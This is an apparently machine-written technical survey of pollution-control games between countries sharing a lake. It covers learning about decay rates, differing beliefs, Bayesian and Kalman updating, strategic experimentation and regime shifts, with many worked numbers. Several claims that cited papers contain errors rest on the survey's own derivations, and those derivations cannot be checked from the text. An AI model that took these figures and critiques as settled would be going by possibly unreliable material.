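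The first price adds up the discounted harm from one unit of emissions. After discounting, the amount left averages μ after one period, dμ² after two, d²μ³ after three, and so on. The second price is a plug-in rule that uses the expected value of μ in the same formula. The third averages the harm over the possible values of μ.

Since μ/(1 − δdμ) is convex in μ, the third price, with anticipated learning, is higher than the second, with beliefs held fixed, whenever μ is uncertain. For example, if δ and d are both 0.95 and μ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the price per unit of c is 3.18 with anticipated learning and 2.73 with beliefs held fixed. Total emissions are the sum of all the A_j − q_j, divided by 2 + (n − 1)γ, so they are always lower under anticipated learning.

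Masoudi and colleagues attribute this to the extra uncertainty that a learner faces, because its future beliefs are random when viewed from today. More simply, a country that holds its beliefs fixed plans as if every period brought a fresh draw from the same mixture of possibilities, so that good and bad periods average out. A country that anticipates learning recognises that μ stays the same, so if pollution persists this year it will tend to persist every year. In this game, a country that understood this but could never observe a shock would choose the same emissions as one that anticipated learning. The persistence of the unknown rate therefore lowers emissions, and the prospect of better information has no separate effect.

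The case with fixed beliefs also describes a common way of making policy. The paper points out that it gives the same choices as *adaptive learning*, in which a player updates its beliefs every period but always plans as if the latest update were the last. A ministry does this when it revises its estimate of the decay rate each year and then reruns a model with that single figure. Careful updating does not correct the error, because the error comes from how the ministry uses its beliefs.

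### When one country emits more

Lower total emissions don't imply that every country emits less. If γ is positive, a country that cuts production raises the market price for its competitors, and a competitor that faces little damage from pollution may produce more.

In an example with two countries, A = 1, γ = 1 and prices like those in the lake, country 2 suffers ten times as much damage per unit of pollution as country 1. When both countries change from fixed beliefs to anticipated learning, country 2's price rises from 0.25 to 0.333 and country 1's from 0.025 to 0.033. Country 2 cuts its emissions from 0.175 to 0.122. Country 1 increases its emissions from 0.400 to 0.422, because the effect of country 2's cutback in the market outweighs that of its own slightly higher price. Total emissions fall from 0.575 to 0.544.

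With two countries, country 1 emits more whenever γ is greater than twice the ratio of its own price increase to country 2's. The ratio here is 0.1, so γ has to exceed 0.2. If the two price increases are equal, γ would have to exceed 2, which the model does not allow. Identical countries therefore all cut their emissions. (After stating the general condition, the paper describes it the wrong way round, as if strong competition made learning reduce such a country's emissions.)

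The same reversal can happen when the countries suffer equal damage but one is much surer of μ than the other, because the surer country's price rises less. Agbo (2014) found a related effect in a shared fishery. Anticipated learning makes future payoffs more uncertain, so everyone catches less. When beliefs differ, a second effect, which Agbo calls a *differential informational externality*, can raise or lower the current catch.

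### Biased beliefs

Comparing a country that has fixed beliefs with one that knows the distribution of μ isolates the effect of a wrong expected value. If the country's expected value of μ is correct, it emits the same amount as the informed country. If it underestimates how much pollution survives, its price is too low and it emits too much, while overestimating survival leads it to emit too little. The paper's proposition has these inequalities reversed, but its emission formulas give the directions stated here. Structural uncertainty can therefore raise emissions, lower them or leave them unchanged.

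Anticipated learning always raises a country's price, so it can reinforce or offset the bias from wrong beliefs. Masoudi and colleagues illustrate this with two players whose shocks follow a beta distribution. Anticipated learning reduces emissions further if wrong beliefs have already reduced them, and reverses part of the increase if wrong beliefs have raised them.

Beliefs that are right on average can still produce a biased price, and the bias depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose an ecologist describes the lake by its residence time, 1/k, the average number of years a tonne stays in the water. This is 50 years at k = 0.02 and 7.1 years at k = 0.14, with an average of 28.6 years. That average corresponds to a decay rate of 0.035 and a price of 0.40. The average decay rate gave 0.25, and the correct price is 0.333. Two ministries with the same evidence could therefore make opposite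 mistakes, one emitting too much (0.75) because its scientists reported the average decay rate, and the other too little (0.60) because its scientists reported the average residence time.

Masoudi and colleagues' general result explains the difference. With beliefs held fixed, unbiased uncertainty about a parameter lowers emissions if μ is convex in that parameter, raises them if μ is concave, and has no effect if μ is linear. Policymakers therefore need the whole distribution of the decay rate, or the average harm calculated from it, not just a single best estimate.

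### Optimists and pessimists

Countries that share a lake can disagree about how fast its pollution decays. Masoudi and colleagues assume that each country knows the others' beliefs and still keeps its own. In the continuous-time lake, each then applies the rule to its own beliefs. If country 1 thinks the probability of slow decay is 80% and country 2 thinks it is 20%, country 1 has a price of 0.433 and emits 0.567, while country 2 has a price of 0.233 and emits 0.767.

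The total of 1.333 is the same as when both countries thought the odds were equal, because the price is linear in the probability. But the disagreement still reduces their combined benefit by 0.01 a year, because an unequal division of a given total produces less benefit than an equal one. *Public bads, heterogeneous beliefs, and the value of information* (Sakamoto, 2015) makes the same point about abatement, which becomes more expensive when pessimists do most of it.

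When one country becomes more optimistic about the environment's capacity to absorb pollution, it emits more. If the countries compete in a market, the others emit less, but Masoudi and colleagues prove that their cuts never fully offset the increase. If all the countries become more optimistic, total emissions rise, although an individual country's emissions may rise or fall. Masoudi and colleagues suggest that this may be why environmentalists highlight poor prospects and play down good news.

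In a fishery, pessimism can have the opposite effect. *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource Under Rational Learning About its Reproduction* (Koulovatianos, 2015) finds that a player who becomes more pessimistic about how well a resource reproduces may exploit it more, because the expected return on leaving fish in the sea falls. Keeping a tonne of phosphorus out of a lake, however, is worth more when phosphorus leaves the lake slowly. Results about beliefs in resource games therefore can't be applied to pollution without checking whether a worse ecological outlook raises or lowers the value of restraint.

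A country can also come to see the situation as riskier while its average belief stays the same. Under anticipated learning, Masoudi and colleagues find that such a country emits less and its market competitors emit more, but total emissions fall. If all the countries see more risk, total emissions still fall, but each country's emissions could rise or fall.

They state this result for any parameter that increases μ, but it fails for the lake's residence time. If the residence time is certain to be 28.6 years, the price is 0.40. If it is equally likely to be 50 or 7.1 years, the mean is the same but the price is 0.333, so greater risk raises emissions. The result holds if the price is a convex function of the uncertain parameter, as it is for the decay rate and μ.

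### What linear damage leaves out

Masoudi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results depend on linear damage, which they chose partly because it makes the game tractable. Linear damage removes the strategic externality and also makes past emissions irrelevant to current decisions. If the countries discover after 20 years that decay is slow, their accumulated pollution is a loss, but it doesn't change the harm from the next tonne. With quadratic damage, that accumulated pollution would make every later tonne more harmful.

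One case with quadratic damage has a simple solution. Return to sP²/2 with s = 0.01 and suppose that the countries will learn the decay rate tomorrow and then follow the linear feedback rule for it. The rule is E = 0.536 − 0.0459P if k is 0.02 and E = 0.802 − 0.0253P if k is 0.14. Today's shadow price is the average of tomorrow's two possible prices, so today's rule is the average of the two rules:

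E = 0.669 − 0.0356P.

The base-case rule, with k known to be 0.08, was E = 0.697 − 0.0333P. Uncertainty about the decay rate therefore still lowers emissions at every stock where both possible rules give positive emissions. In a clean lake the reduction is 4%, compared with 11% in the linear example. When learning takes years, the emission rule depends on both the stock and beliefs, and this shortcut no longer works.

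Whether uncertainty calls for lower emissions also depends on which parameter is unknown. Masoudi and colleagues note that, with linear damage, anticipated learning has no effect on emissions if the countries are uncertain about their benefits or about the damage per unit of pollution. This is because the price c/(r + k) is proportional to c. If c is 0.01 or 0.05 with equal odds, the average harm is the same as the harm at the average c.

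### When better information does harm

Free information can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but it can hurt players in a game because it also changes what the other players do. *Uncertainty, learning and international environmental policy coordination* (Ulph and Maddison, 1997) shows this in a model of global warming in which two identical countries are uncertain about the damage they will suffer but may later learn the truth. Perfect information never makes the countries worse off if they cooperate, but it does if they don't cooperate and the correlation between their damages is below a critical value.

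The linear lake game reproduces this pattern. Suppose that the countries' shadow prices are uncertain, with the same mean, the same variance Var(q) and a correlation of ρ. If both countries learn both prices at the start instead of never learning them, each country's expected discounted payoff changes by

(½ + ρ)Var(q)/r without cooperation and (1 + ρ)Var(q)/r with cooperation.

In this game, information is harmful without cooperation if ρ is below −½. Learning the decay rate k can't do harm this way, because both countries share the lake and k affects them in the same way, so ρ is 1. Learning at the start whether k is 0.02 or 0.14 is worth 1.04 to each country without cooperation and 1.39 with it. Masoudi and colleagues can't rank payoffs across their three cases, because part of the value function can't be compared in general.

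Information can be harmful only if bad news for one country is good news for the other. Suppose k is known to be 0.08 and a study will reveal which country is vulnerable. The vulnerable country's price will be 0.375 and the other's 0.125, so ρ is −1. Before the study, both countries use a price of 0.25 and emit 0.75 each. Afterwards, the vulnerable country emits 0.625 and the other 0.875. Total emissions, and therefore pollution, are unchanged, but the countries now divide production unequally and together get less benefit from it. Each country's expected payoff, judged before the study, falls from 2.34 to 2.15.

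Cooperating countries would ignore the study's result and continue to divide emissions equally, because they would learn nothing from it about the total harm. Ulph and Maddison also built an empirical model that divides the world into OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and all other countries. Perfect information made the OECD countries worse off in this model when the two groups did not cooperate and their damages were negatively correlated.

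A country may also prefer not to know how much it would benefit from lower emissions. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and the Mitigation of Global Warming*, Morath (2008) lets countries invest in finding this out before they decide how much to contribute. Some prefer not to, because a country known to benefit a lot can expect others to leave more of the work to it. This motive is absent from the lake game with linear damage and no market competition, where a country's best emissions do not depend on its neighbour's.

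Sakamoto finds another way accurate information can do harm. His players dislike both risk and ambiguity, which here comes from conflicting scientific estimates. They start with different beliefs and then all receive the same scientific report. If they have underestimated the danger, the report moves their beliefs closer to the evidence and to one another, and both changes help. But it also makes them more confident, and because they are risk-averse, they then do less to prevent pollution. When they have underestimated the danger only slightly, the added confidence outweighs the other two effects and total abatement falls. If the uncertainty in their initial beliefs was also close to that in the report, every player ends up worse off.

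Sakamoto concludes that a body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change should publish assessments only when it has significantly new findings. That advice depends heavily on players' attitudes to risk and ambiguity. In the linear lake game, where countries are risk-neutral, a study that narrowed the range for the decay rate k from 0.02–0.14 to 0.05–0.11 without changing its average would lower the price from 0.333 to 0.267 and raise emissions. But the same study might have pointed to slow decay instead, and the average price over all its possible results would still be 0.333. Both countries would also gain from knowing k, since it affects them alike.

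Making the report deliberately vague is rarely a better option. Sakamoto shows that if all the players are equally confident in their initial beliefs, either a clear report or no report is always at least as good as a noisy one. A noisy report can be better than both when their confidence differs, but he assumes that the players do not suspect that anyone has blurred the findings. Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022) include the source of the information, the IPCC, as a participant in their dynamic game. It receives private and possibly imperfect information about the social cost of emissions, and its goal is closer to a planner's than to any one country's. Governments that know this have a reason to ask whether a report describes the evidence or is meant to make them emit less.

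## Updating beliefs about the ecology while the game is played

The two countries still think their lake's decay rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.14. Each new phosphorus measurement gives them some evidence about which it is. How fast this evidence builds up determines how long they must act on a guess and how long a plug-in rule keeps giving them the wrong price.

### Bayes' rule with two candidate rates

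Suppose again that the shocks to decay are proportional to the stock, so that the share of the stock lost over a short interval is k dt + σdB. Let Y be the sum of these shares since the countries began measuring. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more likely it makes the data than its rival does. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition, and after t years the log-odds in favour of fast decay have changed by

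[(0.14 − 0.02)/σ²] × (Y − 0.08t),

where 0.08 is the midpoint between the two rates. At σ = 0.2 the first factor is 3. If measured losses average 10% a year for five years, Y is 0.5 and the log-odds rise from zero to 0.3. The probability of fast decay goes from 50% to 57%, and in the linear game with c = 0.03 the correct shadow price falls from 0.333 to 0.309.

If the true rate is 0.14, Y exceeds 0.08t by an average of 0.06 a year, so the expected log-odds grow by 0.18 a year. On average, they take about 17 years to reach 3.0, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. The calculation is the same if the true rate is 0.02. After 17 years, there is still an 11% chance that the evidence favours the wrong rate. There is also a 5% chance that the odds in favour of the wrong rate will reach 20 to 1 at some point.

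For any two candidates, the expected log-odds grow each year by the square of the difference between them, divided by 2σ². Halving the difference therefore quadruples the learning time, so telling 0.05 from 0.11 takes about 67 years. Measuring more often doesn't help, because the noise is in the lake, not the instruments. Weekly and yearly records of the same decade contain almost the same evidence about k, although the weekly one gives a much better estimate of σ. Simulations of learning in climate-economy models have found even longer times, more than 90 years on average in one case and possibly thousands when two parameters are unknown.

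### The Kalman filter

The decay rate need not be one of two values. Suppose the countries start with a normal belief about k, with variance P₀ (a variance here, not a stock), and observe k through noise with variance R per year, which is σ² in the lake. The *Kalman filter* is a method for updating an estimate from noisy signals. For a constant such as k, it gives

estimate after t years = (R × initial estimate + P₀Y)/(P₀t + R),

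variance after t years = P₀R/(P₀t + R).

The estimate is a weighted average of the initial guess and the measured rate Y/t, with the guess given the same weight as R/P₀ years of data. If the initial standard deviation is 0.06, as it was with the two candidates, P₀ is 0.0036 and the guess has the same weight as 11 years of data. The variance halves in those 11 years. After 50 years the standard deviation is still 0.026, about a third of the base-case decay rate. The variance does not depend on what the countries observe, so they know in advance how precise their estimate will be at any date.

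### Re-solving the game at every moment

*Enhancing ecological uncertainty predictions in pollution control games through dynamic Bayesian updating* (Zhou, Petrosian and Gao, 2024) adds this kind of learning to a game in discrete periods. It uses the same stock equation as Masoudi and colleagues, in which a random shock multiplies both new emissions and surviving pollution. The shock is normally distributed, with a mean and variance that the players don't know. They update their estimates of both after each signal, and their estimate of the mean is again a weighted average of the initial guess and the signals so far.

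The players also know the rules of the game for only a fixed number of periods ahead and ignore everything beyond that. The simulated forecasts of the stock use a horizon of two periods. If each period were a year, that horizon would be far too short for the lake, because only 21% of the discounted harm from a tonne occurs in the first two years at the base values.

The paper proves that the expected estimate converges to the true mean and that the expected variance of the belief goes to zero. It illustrates this with five identical players over 100 periods, drawing signals with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. These values don't suit a pollution model, because about 31% of the draws are negative, which would turn a positive stock negative, and another 31% are above 1, which would make pollution grow on its own. Masoudi and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping the shock between 0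 and 1.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that players emit less under uncertainty, and they recommend caution to policymakers. Their emission formula does not support the first claim as a general rule. With identical players, emissions depend only on the current estimate of the shock, so they can be too low or too high, as they can under the fixed beliefs in Masoudi and colleagues' game.

The continuous-time version is by Zhou, Petrosian and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium and Belief Evolution in Differential Games*. With the lake's letters for emissions and the stock, it is

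dP/dt = x̄ΣE − (1 − x̄δ)P,

where x̄ is the current estimate of the mean shock and δ is the share of pollution that would otherwise remain. Country i earns E_i(a_i − ΣE) − τ_iP, so the countries compete in a market as well as sharing the pollution. Each knows its own damage cost τ_i but not the others'. It receives noisy signals about theirs, from sources such as market data, and processes them with the Kalman filter.

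The paper proves that the estimates converge to the true values, that their variances go to zero, and that equilibrium emissions converge to those of fully informed players. These long-run results don't establish how fast convergence happens, so they are as compatible with the 17 years in the lake as they would be with 67.

In the simulation, 500 signals arrive over ten units of time, one every 0.02. The estimates, emissions and stocks are nearly the same whether the players update at each signal or continuously, but the paper does not compare the players' payoffs with those from any other rule. For the filter's formula to be right, anyone who copies the set-up must give each signal a variance of 50R rather than R. The average of 500 independent signals with variance R has a variance of R/500, whereas the formula gives about R/10 after ten units of time if the initial belief is vague.

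At every moment, the players in Zhou and colleagues' model solve the whole infinite-horizon game as if their current estimates were final. They carry out the first instant of the solution, receive new signals and solve again. This plug-in rule causes no error for rivals' costs, because emissions are linear in those costs and a player needs only their average. But the harm from a tonne is convex in x̄, so using the average shock makes the shadow price too low.

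In the lake, the correct price is [1 + (4/3)p(1 − p)] times the plug-in price, where p is the current probability of slow decay. The correction is 33% at even odds and 6% at odds of 20 to 1. Learning therefore eventually removes most of the error, but the countries emit too much until then.

A model can instead include beliefs in the state, alongside the stock. *Bayesian Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024) does this for games with very many small players. The signals depend on the true parameter, but the parameter enters each player's Hamilton–Jacobi equation only through the player's belief.

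A third approach is Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a parameter value at random from its current belief and acts as if that value were true. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) studies players who face the same unknown drift, each observing only its own state. They affect one another only through their costs, so the game has no shared stock. In the lake example, a country that drew 0.02 half the time and 0.14 the other half would have the right shadow price on average, 0.333. But its emissions would switch between 0.50 and 0.833, and it would lose 0.014 a year relative to the best choice, four times the loss under the plug-in rule.

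### Two errors in the printed solution

The 2025 paper's emission formula does not follow from its own HJB equation. Since damage is linear, the value function has the form V_i = A_iP + B_i. Putting this into the equation, with ρ as the discount rate, and matching the terms in P gives

ρA_i = −τ_i − (1 − x̄δ)A_i, so A_i = −τ_i/(ρ + 1 − x̄δ).

The paper's appendix has the opposite sign on both terms on the right of the first equation and gets −τ_i/(1 − x̄δ − ρ). The decay rate in this model is 1 − x̄δ, so the correct expression is the familiar harm per tonne, τ/(r + k), and the printed one is τ/(k − r). For the lake with c = 0.03, the printed version gives a shadow price of 0.75 instead of 0.25. It is undefined at k = 0.04, and at k = 0.02 it is −1.5, as if pollution were a benefit. The paper's condition δ ≤ 1 − ρ keeps the printed denominator from turning negative as long as x̄ is at most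 1, but the correct formula doesn't need this condition.

The second error concerns how the countries respond to one another. Write c̄ for −x̄/(ρ + 1 − x̄δ) and τ̄_i for the others' estimate of country i's cost. Country i's best emissions satisfy

a_i − 2E_i − (expected emissions of the others) + c̄τ_i = 0.

To solve these conditions, first replace each τ_i by its estimate and add them up, which gives expected total emissions of (Σa + c̄Στ̄)/(n + 1). Substituting back gives

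E_i = a_i − Σa/(n + 1) − c̄Στ̄/(n + 1) + (c̄/2)(τ̄_i + τ_i).

The printed formula has −(n² − n + 2)/[4(n + 1)] as the coefficient on c̄Στ̄, and nτ̄_i/2 in place of τ̄_i in the last bracket. The two versions agree for two countries but not for more:

| Number of countries | Coefficient on c̄Στ̄: correct / printed | Coefficient on c̄τ̄_i: correct / printed | Net coefficient on c̄τ for identical, informed countries: correct / printed |
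|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/3 / −1/3 | 1/2 / 1/2 | 1/3 / 1/3 |
| 3 | −1/4 / −1/2 | 1/2 / 3/4 | 1/4 / −1/4 |
| 5 | −1/6 / −11/12 | 1/2 / 5/4 | 1/6 / −17/6 |

Since c̄ is negative, the last column should be positive, so that greater damage lowers emissions. With three countries, the printed formula makes emissions rise by exactly as much as they should fall. The intermediate steps in the appendix lead to the correct coefficients, so the error occurs at the end.

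The convergence result still holds after both corrections, because the correct emissions also vary smoothly with the estimates. A smaller error is that the printed solution for the estimate of τ_i omits the initial guess, which affects early estimates but not the limit. The emission formula in the 2024 paper passes the same check.

### Learning from what rivals do

Everything in the corrected formula except τ_i is public, so anyone who observes country i's emissions once can work out its damage cost exactly. Slow learning from market data therefore makes sense only if countries can't observe each other's emissions.

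*Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) infers a player's costs from observed play. The method looks for cost functions that make the observed behaviour approximately consistent with the HJB equations, and it produces a probability distribution over them instead of a single answer.

A country may want to influence the conclusions that others draw from what they see. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (2026) analyses linear-quadratic games in which each player has private, noisy observations and every player's actions affect the state that the others are trying to estimate.

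Countries sharing the lake face the same temptation if they can hide emissions. Suppose the stock is 10 and country 1 secretly emits an extra 0.2 a year. Country 2 sees the phosphorus clearing more slowly than reported emissions would explain, so it underestimates the decay rate by 0.02. It then raises its shadow price and cuts its own emissions. If country 2 were suspicious, it would allow for hidden emissions, but it could no longer treat the stock as direct evidence about the ecology.

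### Normal beliefs and infinite harm

The Kalman filter's normal distribution, though convenient, does not suit a decay rate. The harm from a tonne equals c/(r + k) only if k is greater than −r. If k were −0.05, phosphorus would grow at 5% a year, faster than the discount rate shrinks the damage, and total harm would be infinite. A normal belief with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06 puts a 2.3% probability on values below −0.04. That makes the average harm infinite, so no correct shadow price exists.

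More data reduces this probability but never to zero. If the estimate stays at 0.08, the probability is about 0.07% after 17 years, and the average harm is still infinite. The same problem affects the expected share of a tonne that remains after t years, which is e^(−0.08t + 0.0018t²) under the initial belief. This share falls for 22 years, then rises, and exceeds 100% after 44 years.

A plug-in rule hides all this because it uses only the mean and returns 0.25, which looks harmless. The same difficulty underlies the 2024 model by Zhou and colleagues, in which beliefs about the mean shock follow a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

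Cutting off the belief at −r still leaves the average harm infinite, because c/(r + k) rises too steeply near that point. Ruling out negative decay rates makes the average finite, since the harm can then never exceed c/r, or 0.75. A gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, gives a price of 0.309 with the same mean and standard deviation. A modeller who wants to average the harm correctly should therefore choose a belief that excludes negative decay rates, even though the updating is less simple.

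### Pollution as an experiment

So far the countries could not affect how fast they learned, because the shocks grew with the stock. This is a reasonable assumption for wet years that flush the lake, but less so for floods that wash phosphorus in from the fields. When the shocks have a constant size σ, as in dP = (ΣE − kP)dt + σdZ, a larger stock makes decay easier to see. The expected log-odds now grow by

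(0.14 − 0.02)²P²/(2σ²)

a year. At σ = 1 and a stock of 5, this is 0.18, and 20-to-1 odds again take 17 years. At a stock of 10 they take about four years, and at a stock of 1 more than 400. The countries can hardly find out how fast a clean lake clears.

Emissions therefore become experiments. If p is the probability of slow decay, the HJB equation gains the term

½[0.12p(1 − p)P/σ]² × ∂²V/∂p²,

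which is the value of the information that arrives at each moment. Because it contains P², the value function is no longer linear in the stock even when damage is. The simple solution of the linear-state game is lost, and the countries have to solve for emissions as a function of both the stock and beliefs, usually by computer.

Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, do this for a single manager of a shallow lake. The manager doesn't know whether the lake starts to recycle old phosphorus at a concentration of 0.2 or 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *passive* learner, the adaptive learner described earlier, plans as if its latest beliefs were final. An *active* learner accounts for how today's emissions affect what it will know tomorrow. Bond and Loomis define experimentation as the difference between the two learners' emission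 rules.

The two hypotheses predict different amounts of recycling only when the concentration is between 0.2 and 0.7. A manager who experiments emits more than a passive learner within that range and less outside it, so the wish to learn can make a manager either less or more cautious. The manager does not experiment if the probability of the low threshold is 40% or less.

In Bond and Loomis' simulations, active learning improves only slightly on passive learning. In one pair of simulations, beliefs converged within 19 periods when the threshold was low and 31 when it was high. Active learning raised the discounted payoff over the first 20 years by 0.4% with the low threshold and 2.6% with the high one. In 1,000 further simulations of each case, the active learner did better 89% of the time with the high threshold but only 45% with the low one, where extra pollution does more damage. These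 figures do not measure the loss from a plug-in rule, because the passive learner already averages over both hypotheses.

When several countries share the lake, every country that measures it benefits from an experiment, whichever country ran it. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, study players who choose between a safe option and a risky one with an unknown average payoff, and who all see the results. Each player has a reason to let the others experiment. But the prospect that others will experiment later also encourages a player to experiment now, to get the information from those later experiments sooner.

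*Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2019) gives a simple formula for free-riding when players do not discount future payoffs, an assumption that removes the encouragement effect. The formula uses the ratio of the expected gain from knowing the truth, compared with always playing safe, to the expected current loss from choosing the risky option. If free outside information is negligible, the share of effort each player devotes to the risky option equals this ratio divided by the number of other players, up to a maximum of 1. At a ratio of 1.5, each player spends half its effort experimenting when there are 4 players, and a tenth when there are 16. Total experimentation falls from 2 to 1.6 times one player's full effort, although four times as many players would benefit from it.

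A country that emits more into a shared lake to learn about k gives its neighbour information but also dirtier water, and it ignores part of both effects. In the linear example with even odds, raising the stock from 5 to 10 would do the neighbour expected harm of 1.67, while immediate certainty about k would be worth only 1.04 to it. The neighbour would rather stay uncertain than learn k this way, so if countries free-ride and do too little of this kind of experimentation, the result is not necessarily a loss.

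The free-riding result also depends on the kind of equilibrium. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) drops the requirement that actions depend only on current beliefs. Efficient experimentation is then possible in equilibrium if payoffs contain Wiener noise, as in Bolton and Harris's model. If information arrives only in sudden bursts, players can overcome free-riding fully when the bursts are not very informative and partly when they are very informative.

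In a laboratory version of such a game, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) found behaviour consistent with strategic free-riding. Their subjects also switched between options more often than the welfare-optimal equilibrium predicts, and some became "lonely pioneers" who experimented while others did not.

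## Allowing for thresholds and sudden lasting damage

Raising the stock to learn about the decay rate is safe only if the lake recovers afterwards, and some systems don't recover. If the stock passes a critical level, a lake may stop clearing phosphorus, and the damage then lasts however sharply the countries cut their emissions. A sudden, lasting change in damage or decay is called a *regime shift*. Its effect on the game depends on whether the countries know the critical stock exactly beforehand, know only the chance of a shift each year, or know only that a critical stock exists.

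### A critical stock that everyone knows

Boucekkine, Ruan and Zou (2023), in *The irreversible pollution game*, study two countries whose shared stock loses its natural decay above a known threshold P̄. The loss is irreversible in the sense that nature no longer brings the stock down. Let D(P) be the amount that decay removes in a year, which was kP in the earlier games, and let D′ be its slope. Cooperating countries reach the threshold, at least from some starting stocks, if

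(r + D′)(A − D/2) > 2sP̄,

with D and D′ taken at the threshold. If the inequality is reversed, they never reach it. (Halving the paper's payoffs puts the condition into the lake's letters.)

The condition compares A − D/2, the marginal benefit of emissions when they just offset decay, with the shadow price 2sP̄/(r + D′), the harm an extra tonne does to both countries together. Near the threshold, an extra tonne also slows the removal of the rest of the stock, so D′ is often negative, which raises the shadow price.

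Boucekkine and colleagues take their numbers from the one-country model of Tahvonen and Withagen (1996), which they extend. In the lake model's notation, A is 9, s is 0.002, r is 0.2, and decay near the threshold is 20 − 0.1P, which reaches zero at a stock of 200. At that stock the joint shadow price is 0.8/0.1 = 8, which is less than the 9 that the first tonne emitted is worth, so even cooperating countries cross the threshold, and the stock settles at 450. They would stay below the threshold if s were 0.00225 or more. They would also never cross at a discount rate of 10% or less, because the left side of the condition would not be positive.

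Without cooperation, the solution starts with stocks above the threshold P̄, where decay is zero and a quadratic value function works as it did in the base case. Its value at P̄ then serves as an end condition for stocks below the threshold, where the value function is no longer quadratic. The equation for these lower stocks is the slope equation for smooth rules, with D(P) in place of kP. Once the linear rule has been chosen for stocks above P̄, the threshold therefore provides the end condition whose absence gave the base game many equilibria.

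When decay has already fallen to zero at the threshold, countries that do not cooperate cross the threshold if and only if it lies below the stock at which they would settle in a lake with no decay. With s at 0.002, that stock is 940, far above the threshold of 200. They would cross at any s up to about 0.0106, nearly five times the cooperative limit of 0.00225. Between these two values, the lake loses its capacity to clean itself only because the countries fail to cooperate.

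Boucekkine and colleagues also conclude that open-loop plans cross the threshold more often than feedback rules do, because countries that observe the stock can respond as it rises. This would reverse the base-case ranking. But they compare the open-loop condition, (r + D′)(A − D/2) > sP̄, with a feedback condition that has 1.5sP̄ on the right, and the second condition is sufficient for crossing but not necessary. Their exact condition implies the opposite ranking whenever A exceeds D/2 at the threshold. In the example, countries cross if s is below 0.0045 under open-loop plans and below 0.0106 under feedback rules. The strategic externality therefore seems to make crossing more likely, as the base case would suggest.

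The paper also compares equal and unequal divisions of the same total damage. If the threshold is high enough and the difference between the countries is small, total emissions at the threshold are no higher than with equal damage, so the countries cross it no more often. A country that bears most of the damage has less reason to wait for its neighbour to act. After crossing, the long-run stock is 940 if the two countries share the damage equally, 937 if one has s = 0.0015 and the other 0.0025, and 900 if one bears all the damage.

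These long-run figures assume that countries can remove pollution from the lake. With no decay, the stock can stay constant only if total emissions are zero. A country that suffers no damage emits 9 a year for ever, so the other has to remove the same amount. If neither can remove pollution, the stock rises without limit, and unequal damage becomes the worst case instead of the better one.

### A shift that could come at any time

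Scientists often don't know the critical stock, but they can estimate roughly how likely a shift is. The *hazard rate* h is the chance per year that the shift happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h stays at 0.03, the expected wait is about 33 years.

Take the linear lake game, with damage cP, and suppose that the shift doubles c for good. After the shift, a tonne does each country discounted harm of q₁ = 2c/(r + k). Before it, the tonne does harm of c a year, fades at the rate k, and has a chance h of turning into a tonne with the higher price. The shadow price is therefore

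q₀ = (c + hq₁)/(r + k + h).

At the base values and h = 0.03, this is 10c, compared with 8.33c if there were no threat. The formula is a weighted average of the no-threat price c/(r + k) and the price after the shift, with weights proportional to r + k and h. A possible shift therefore lowers emissions today if it would make a tonne more harmful, and raises them if less harmful. Any other damage from the shift does not affect today's emissions as long as the countries cannot affect its timing.

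With c = 0.03, the same value as in the example with an unknown decay rate, three kinds of shift compare as follows:

| What the shift does | Shadow price after | Shadow price before | Emissions per country before: without / with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift is possible | – | 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| Damage per unit doubles | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.40 |
| The decay rate falls from 0.08 to 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.40 |
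| The lake dies, and more pollution does no further harm | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.60 |

In the last row, the threat has exactly the same effect as raising the discount rate from 4% to 7%. The countries pollute more because the lake may soon be impossible to protect. The table also helps to explain a contrast that de Zeeuw and Zemel point out for a single planner in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*. A random jump in the damage function leads to precaution, whereas models of catastrophes have given ambiguous results.

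A constant threat does not bring the countries' interests closer together. In the linear game, each country emits A − q without cooperation and A − 2q with it, where q is the shadow price, so each loses q²/2 a year by not cooperating. This loss is 0.031 without a threat, 0.045 under the threat before damage doubles, and 0.125 after it doubles.

Nkuiya (2011), in *International Emission Strategies under the Threat of a Sudden Jump in Damages*, solves the version with quadratic damage for any number of countries. The method is to work backwards. After the jump, the game is the base case with a higher s, which gives a response m₁ to the stock. Before it, for two countries, the response m₀ satisfies

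3m₀² + (2k + r + h)m₀ − (s + hm₁) = 0.

If s doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 and h is 0.03, the lake's linear rule is E = 0.681 − 0.0348P before the jump and E = 0.614 − 0.0549P after it.

| | No threat | Waiting for the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock the lake heads for, feedback | 9.50 | 9.10 | 6.48 |
| Stock the lake heads for, cooperation | 4.84 | 4.53 | 2.68 |
| Payoff per country from a clean lake, feedback | 0.79 | −0.31 | −1.20 |
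| Payoff per country from a clean lake, cooperation | 3.03 | 2.34 | 1.76 |

(The cooperative figures allow emissions to go slightly below zero just after a late jump. Ruling that out would lower 4.53 and 2.34 a little.)

The threat lowers both stocks, as Nkuiya proves in general, but here only by 4% without cooperation and 6% with it. The payoff lost through non-cooperation grows from 2.24 to 2.65. When the jump comes, emissions drop immediately. If the lake's stock has reached 9.10 by then, each country's emissions fall from 0.364 to 0.115. Nkuiya states in the main text that emissions rise suddenly at this moment, but the inequalities in the appendix imply a drop.

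Nkuiya also finds that the threat can leave countries better off in the steady state than they would have been without it, because high damage makes them keep the stock so much lower. However, the threat always lowers the discounted payoff measured from the start.

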